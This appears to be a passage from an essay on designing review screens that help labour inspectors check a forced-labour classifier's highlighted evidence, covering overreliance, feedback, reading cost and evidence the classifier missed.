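A compromise would be to show the evidence immediately for most reports, but to ask inspectors for a first decision before showing it for a random one in ten. An office that reviews 200 reports a week would then collect 200 unaided decisions in ten weeks. If the classifier is wrong on 15% of those reports, about 30 of the decisions would show how inspectors respond to wrong labels. The sample should include reports that the classifier didn't flag. One in ten is only a guess at a tolerable amount of extra work.

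### "I don't know" and feedback

Participants in the contract experiment rarely used their "I don't know" option. The researchers introduced it together with other changes, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. A label such as "can't tell from this report" might be easier to choose, because it attributes the uncertainty to the document.

Feedback has better support, because it produced the largest improvement in the contract experiment. In an inspector's normal work, though, nobody knows the right answer immediately. An office could instead mix in reports that several experts have already checked and discuss the results with the inspector later. The reports need checking because feedback based on a wrong label would teach the inspector to make the same mistake. It is also unknown whether feedback delayed by a month works as well as feedback given within a minute.

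Inspectors can also give feedback on the classifier. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues suggest that highlights encourage people to correct a model when they disagree with it. But only four of the 114 comments in their study concerned the model's accuracy, so a free-text comment box may produce little feedback on accuracy. Buttons for "wrong passage" and "missed passage" would take less effort, although their value is also a guess.

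### When checking is easier than reading

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only if they help people verify the answer. By this standard, an accurate account of the model's reasoning isn't enough. A route marked on a maze meets the standard because people can check it by following it, which takes much less time than finding a route themselves. Many predictions can't be checked this way. For instance, no passage in a court file can prove that a defendant will reoffend.

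Suppose an inspector has a 3,000-word investigation of a fish-processing company. The classifier flags "retention of identity documents" and shows a 100-word passage. If the passage settles the question in a share $q$ of such documents, and she reads the whole text of the others, the average number of words she reads is

$$100 + (1-q) \times 3000$$

On average, she reads less than the full document if $q$ is above 100/3000, or about 3%. In the 46-word *Gazette* report, the sentence about the passports has 17 words, so it would have to settle the question 37% of the time to break even. Passages therefore have much more potential to save reading in long documents.

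The same calculation works for the legal review system, whose best 50-word passage matched the attorney's in a third of responsive documents. If each document had 1,000 words, an attorney who read that passage first, and the full document only when the passage didn't match, would read about 720 words on average.

However, no passage can prove that an indicator is absent, so the inspector still has to read the remaining 2,900 words to rule out the other ten. Even the passage about the passports could mislead her. Page 2 may describe a manager who keeps them in a locked office, while page 9 explains that the workers asked him to store them and have their own keys. She could reject the label only if she read page 9 or the system showed her evidence against it.

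Existing experiments only partly fit the argument. The tutors who judged short replies took longer with explanations, as the argument predicts, but moderators saved time on posts that took only about 18 seconds to review. Perhaps the tags helped them decide which part of the rule applied as well as where to look.

### Evidence that nobody highlighted

Highlights can save reviewers time, but a reviewer who skips more of the unhighlighted text can miss more evidence. Suppose 100 reports describe confiscated passports. An inspector who reads everything recognizes 90 of them, and the classifier flags 80. If she looks only at flagged passages, she will find at most 80. If she reads everything and also checks the flags, she could find 98, provided that her mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. She and the classifier will probably miss some of the same difficult reports, so the gain would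 be smaller.

A classifier that highlights text could help or harm an expert reviewer, depending on whether she still reads the rest of the report. Lay people who judged toxic comments seem to have overlooked text that wasn't highlighted, but nobody has measured this effect in professionals who read long documents.

Some readers do notice when an important phrase isn't highlighted. One participant in the study of layouts complained that the classifier missed the racial meaning of "big lipped", "which was not even highlighted". But this participant was reading a single sentence and already knew what the phrase implied. An unmarked phrase would be much easier to overlook on page 9 of an investigation.

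A screen could reduce the problem by listing every indicator, including those for which the classifier found nothing. The words "no passage found" are safer than "not present" because they describe the result of a search. For each indicator without a passage, the screen could also show the passage that came closest to the cut-off. Showing more passages would help reviewers find more missed evidence but would take them longer to check, and the best number to show is unknown.

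### A screen for a forced-labour auditor

The table shows how an interface could combine these choices when an inspector opens the *Harbour Gazette* report. "Tested with experts" means that professionals, or people trained in the subject, took part in a relevant study. None of these studies involved labour inspectors.

| Order | What appears | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The full report with its source and date. In one report out of ten, nothing else appears until she has chosen the indicators herself. | Tested with lay people only | A first decision reduced overreliance. The one-in-ten sample is a guess. |
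| 2 | In the other nine, tags in the text from the start. "The plant manager" is the holder, "their passports" the document, and "keeps them in a locked office" the means of control. | Tested with experts | Moderators worked faster with tags that people had written. |
| 3 | Beside the report, the complete sentence for each of the two labels found. | Tested with experts | Clinicians rated a sentence above a heatmap, but didn't use it to make decisions. |
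| 4 | The heading "Evidence in this report" above those sentences. | Untested | It avoids a claim about the classifier's reasons. |
| 5 | The definition of each indicator, hidden until she opens it. | Tested with experts | Most moderators used the rule's text only when in doubt, and it saved no time. |
| 6 | The classifier's confidence, if a check shows that it matches the classifier's accuracy. | Untested | Every version of the contract experiment showed it, so its effect is unknown. |
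| 7 | The other nine indicators with "no passage found", and the closest candidate one click away. | Untested | It may remind her to look for missed evidence. |
| 8 | The buttons "present", "not present" and "can't tell from this report" for each indicator. | Untested | People with legal training had a similar option, but nobody tested it separately. |
| 9 | A link, "Question this label", to the words that most affected the prediction, with common phrases and label counts. | Tested with lay people only | Phrases with a chart helped people understand puzzling words. |
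| 10 | Each month, her results on reports that several experts have checked. | Tested with experts | Immediate feedback helped people who checked contracts. Monthly feedback is untested. |

For the *Gazette*'s story about the travel agent, the same screen would show the agent as the holder, the customers' passports as the document, and no passage for the means of control. The inspector can choose "not present" without knowing how the classifier works. If she then opens "Question this label" and finds "Harbour Gazette" at the top of the list, she can send the report to the model auditor.
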